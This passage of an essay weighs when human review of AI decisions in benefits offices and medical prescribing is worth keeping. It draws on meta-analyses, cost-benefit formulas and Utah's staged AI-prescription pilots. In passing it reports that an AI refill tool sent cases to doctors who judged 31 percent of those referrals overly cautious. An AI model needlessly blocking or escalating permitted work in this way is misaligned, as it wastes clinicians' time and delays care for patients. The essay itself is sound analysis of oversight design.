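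Himmelreich and Green agree that reviewers often fail but draw nearly opposite conclusions. Himmelreich would let a good AI decide without the reviewer. Green opposes governments relying on algorithms alone, and thinks they should not use an untrustworthy algorithm even with a reviewer. An office therefore has to know how good its tool is before it can apply either argument.

### Whether people improve on a good AI

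The largest body of evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear. In October 2026 it covered 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If results follow a bell curve, a random result from a human-AI team would beat a random result from the better solo performer about 40 percent of the time.

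The second comparison rests on only 54 experiments, which varied widely, and removing outliers reduced the gap to 0.20. The comparison also sets a demanding standard, because the researchers learn from the results who was better, while an office has to choose beforehand. The experiments covered all kinds of joint work, not just review. Teams came closer to the standard, or beat it, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

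Their earlier meta-analysis, from 2024, found that adding a person helped when the person was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors relied on it in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the four predict that AI working alone could be ready for some medical tasks by 2030, and that doctors who check it are likely to make its results worse. In one study they cite, an OpenAI model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while twenty internists did so in 15.9 percent of a 302-case subset.

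They also cite a review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. This does not show that the doctors did harm. Two of the four authors have financial interests in medical AI companies, and they acknowledge in the essay that most of the evidence comes from simulated patients.

The physician Sumant Ranji objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that better scores on a task do not always mean better care. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The AI worked alongside clinicians, so the trial provides little evidence about AI working alone. It is still a good reason to measure outcomes for patients or claimants before removing human reviewers.

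### Different mistakes, emergencies and consent

People who are less accurate than an AI on average can still correct it if they make different mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' study, people's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while two models' errors correlated at 0.60. Someone who always knew whether to believe the committee or Sonnet would have answered 78.0 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 65.3 percent for Sonnet alone.

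Nobody knows whether the person or the AI is right on each item, and the rules the researchers tried for choosing between them did not help on average. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports less room for improvement. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9 percent of items, and combining their answers added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy.

Somebody must also be able to take over when the AI fails, but this is a weak argument for reviewing every draft. A referee who reviewed 25 drafts a week instead of 50, at 20 minutes each, would have time to write four rulings herself. Writing them would probably prepare her better for an outage than reviewing the other 25 drafts.

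Human oversight also gives people somebody to hold to account, though a company can fill part of that role. When Utah let Nolla Health use AI to prescribe acne treatments, the state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) made the company fully responsible for monitoring the service and barred it from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. A patient harmed by the treatment can sue without finding a doctor who signed the prescription. But a person who is refused benefits also wants reasons from somebody who can change the decision, which damages do not provide.

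Some people simply want a human to decide. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, answered the *JAMA* essay by saying that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asking whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Acne patients in Utah choose the service and give informed consent, but a benefits claimant cannot take her case to another agency, so the benefits office has more reason to offer a human decision. Letting her request one after a refusal is a partial solution at best because, as Green points out, many people lack the knowledge or means to ask, and by then the decision has already harmed them.

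Where the law requires a human reviewer, as it does for some decisions in Europe, the office cannot settle these questions for itself.

### When a correction is worth the spoiled answers

The remaining reply, that average accuracy hides rare disasters, is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose the reviewer's verdict always prevails. Review then changes the result only when she and the AI disagree. Let Ω be the opportunity (she is right and the AI wrong) and *R* the risk (the reverse), both as shares of all cases. If *B* is the benefit of correcting an error, *H* the harm of spoiling a correct answer and *L* the labour cost per case, review pays when

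Ω*B* > *RH* + *L*

If labour is free, review is worth keeping only when *B*/*H*, the benefit of a correction divided by the harm of a spoiled answer, exceeds *R*/Ω, the risk divided by the opportunity. For the unaided committees in Shi and colleagues' study, the opportunity was 12.7 percent and the risk 15.5 percent, so the benefit of a correction had to be more than about 1.2 times the harm of a spoiled answer. With Top-N help, the opportunity was about 7.1 percent and the risk about 10.7 percent, which raised the threshold to about 1.5 times. On these figures, whenever either kind of review was worth having, unaided review was worth more.

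Shi and colleagues deliberately chose question sets on which an AI model scored below 70 percent, so there were many errors to correct. In an office with a better tool, the balance is less favourable. The table assumes a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct drafts:

| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 drafts | Correct drafts spoiled per 1,000 | Value a correction needs, compared with a spoiled answer |
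|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 0.75 times |
| 95% | 30 | 47.5 | 1.6 times |
| 99% | 6 | 49.5 | 8.3 times |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct drafts she might wrongly change. This is the best argument for eventually removing her, and it applies even if she stays diligent and skilled.

It does depend on her verdict being final. In the 95 percent row, if a review costs $15 and a spoiled answer does $1,000 of harm, a correction has to be worth about $2,100 to justify review. If a rejection instead leads to a fresh examination that costs $90 and always finds the right answer, no correct draft is spoiled, and a correction has to be worth only about $730. An office should try this change before it abandons review.

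Now suppose that the tool makes 500 errors in 10,000 drafts. Ten of them lead to evictions and cost the claimant $100,000 each, and the rest cost $1,000 each. A reviewer with the final say who catches 60 percent of both kinds prevents $894,000 of harm. Her labour and the 475 correct drafts she spoils cost a total of $625,000, so review is worth keeping. If she catches the same share of ordinary errors but misses all ten severe ones, she prevents only $294,000 of harm, which is less than review costs. Her accuracy in the two examples differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

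A reviewer can also cause disasters. If one in 50 of the drafts she spoils also led to an eviction, the harm would exceed $1.4 million, and review would cost more than it saved even if she caught six of the severe errors. An office that keeps reviewers to prevent disasters needs to plant severe errors in some drafts and check whether the reviewers catch them.

The rule also treats each case separately, so it leaves out whether reviewers keep or lose their skill, and the warning an office gets when they suddenly disagree with the tool more often. It leaves out a claimant's interest in a human decision too. These benefits are hard to measure, but an office that keeps review for their sake should check that its reviewers actually provide them.

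### Reviewing only some cases

*B* and *H* differ between kinds of case, so human review may be worth keeping for some kinds and not others. A wrongful refusal may leave a family without rent money, while a wrongful payment costs the state money it can sometimes recover. An office that thinks wrongful refusals are worse could review only the drafts that refuse benefits. Any error its referees corrected would then be a wrongful refusal, though they would cause a wrongful payment whenever they overturned a correct draft.

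This is review by exception. *READY or Not* (2026) similarly treats supervision of AI agents as a limited resource and assesses an agent together with the policy for overseeing it. To use supervision well, an office has to know where its tool is unreliable, which it doesn't at the start. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes an algorithm that learns from each human check which tasks need more checking. Methods of this kind also prioritize tasks that people have rarely checked, because a task may look safe only for lack of evidence.

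Often the AI itself chooses which cases to send to a human. Since before the acne pilot, Utah has been testing a tool from another company, Doctronic, that renews existing prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the tool recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the rest to doctors, who thought 31 percent of those referrals were overly cautious. Excess caution wastes time, but mistakes in the cases the AI doesn't refer are more dangerous because nobody sees them. The office therefore also has to review a random sample of those cases.

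A referee who reviews only exceptions sees errors more often, which should help her stay alert. She also keeps practising on hard cases. But she may forget what an ordinary case looks like, and a trainee would have no simple cases to start with.

### Withdrawing review in stages

The acne pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, withdraws doctors gradually. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles, and the AI produces a treatment plan within about 15 minutes. It can prescribe only treatments for the skin's surface. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages. Nobody has measured their effect on the doctors, so the last column is a prediction:

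| Patients | What doctors do | Likely effect on their competence |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100, over at least four weeks | Two doctors separately approve each prescription before the patient gets it | They judge every case but start from the AI's answer, for too short a time to forget much |
| Up to 500, over at least eight weeks | A doctor reviews every case after the AI has prescribed, at least weekly | They can learn from how patients respond, but may read less carefully because the prescription has already gone out |
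| All later patients | A doctor reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a referral or side effect | They see few ordinary cases and a growing share of problems |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with its doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions are sensible, but the samples are small. If doctors agree in 95 of 100 cases, the true agreement rate could be from about 89 to 98 percent. If none of 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 0.6 percent. That may be tolerable for acne creams, but in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser says he also sees promise in radiology.

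Agreement is also a poor measure of safety if doctors defer to the AI, because the quickest way to reach 95 percent is to approve carelessly. The Doctronic pilot has a related problem, because its second review could only raise the agreement rate. The first doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, and a second doctor then reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved. After both reviews, at least one doctor had found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all cases.

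In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials refused, arguing that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. Green warned about using human review to justify a system in this way. But the officials also required monthly reports and an analysis of every disagreement, and the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. In an early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentioned no serious safety incidents but acknowledged that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet.

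A commentary from Penn LDI, a health policy institute, objects that doctors earn the right to prescribe through years of education, supervised training, standard tests and a licence. The stages resemble a very short period of supervised training. Nolla says it had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

The conditions Nolla announced don't cover what doctors can still do without the AI. This hardly matters for now, because doctors can treat acne elsewhere. Nolla's adviser argues that dermatologists would have more time for melanoma, which might improve the skills that matter most. But if most acne patients used such services, new doctors would have few places to learn, and a state that wanted to return to full review might not find enough people able to do it.

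It would help if, in the last stage, the doctor wrote her own prescription for each sampled patient from the photographs and questionnaire before seeing the AI's. She would get some practice, and her agreement would be better evidence that the AI was right. The state should also decide in advance what rate of disagreement would return the pilot to the previous stage.

### Moving people from cases to rules and audits

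Green would make institutional oversight, rather than review of individual cases, the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that any human oversight the agency proposes works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. In a benefits office, referees could also decide which kinds of case the algorithm may handle and audit its decisions afterwards.

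Audits can take far less time than review. Eight referees who each review 50 drafts a week, at 20 minutes per draft, spend a total of about 133 hours a week. If they instead decided a random 5 percent of the cases from scratch, at two hours per case, they would need 40 hours, and each referee would get five hours a week of practice at deciding cases.

As with sampling an agent's work, audits would let most wrong rulings go out. If the tool is right 95 percent of the time, the audit would on average include one of the week's 20 wrong rulings. Audits therefore suit decisions that are easy to reverse, or errors that follow a pattern. If a referee discovers that the tool ignores photographed payslips, the office can correct that fault for every later claimant and search for earlier claimants it affected. If a decision could make somebody lose their home before anyone audits it, the office still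 needs a human reviewer to check it first, and has to make sure that the reviewer can do so.
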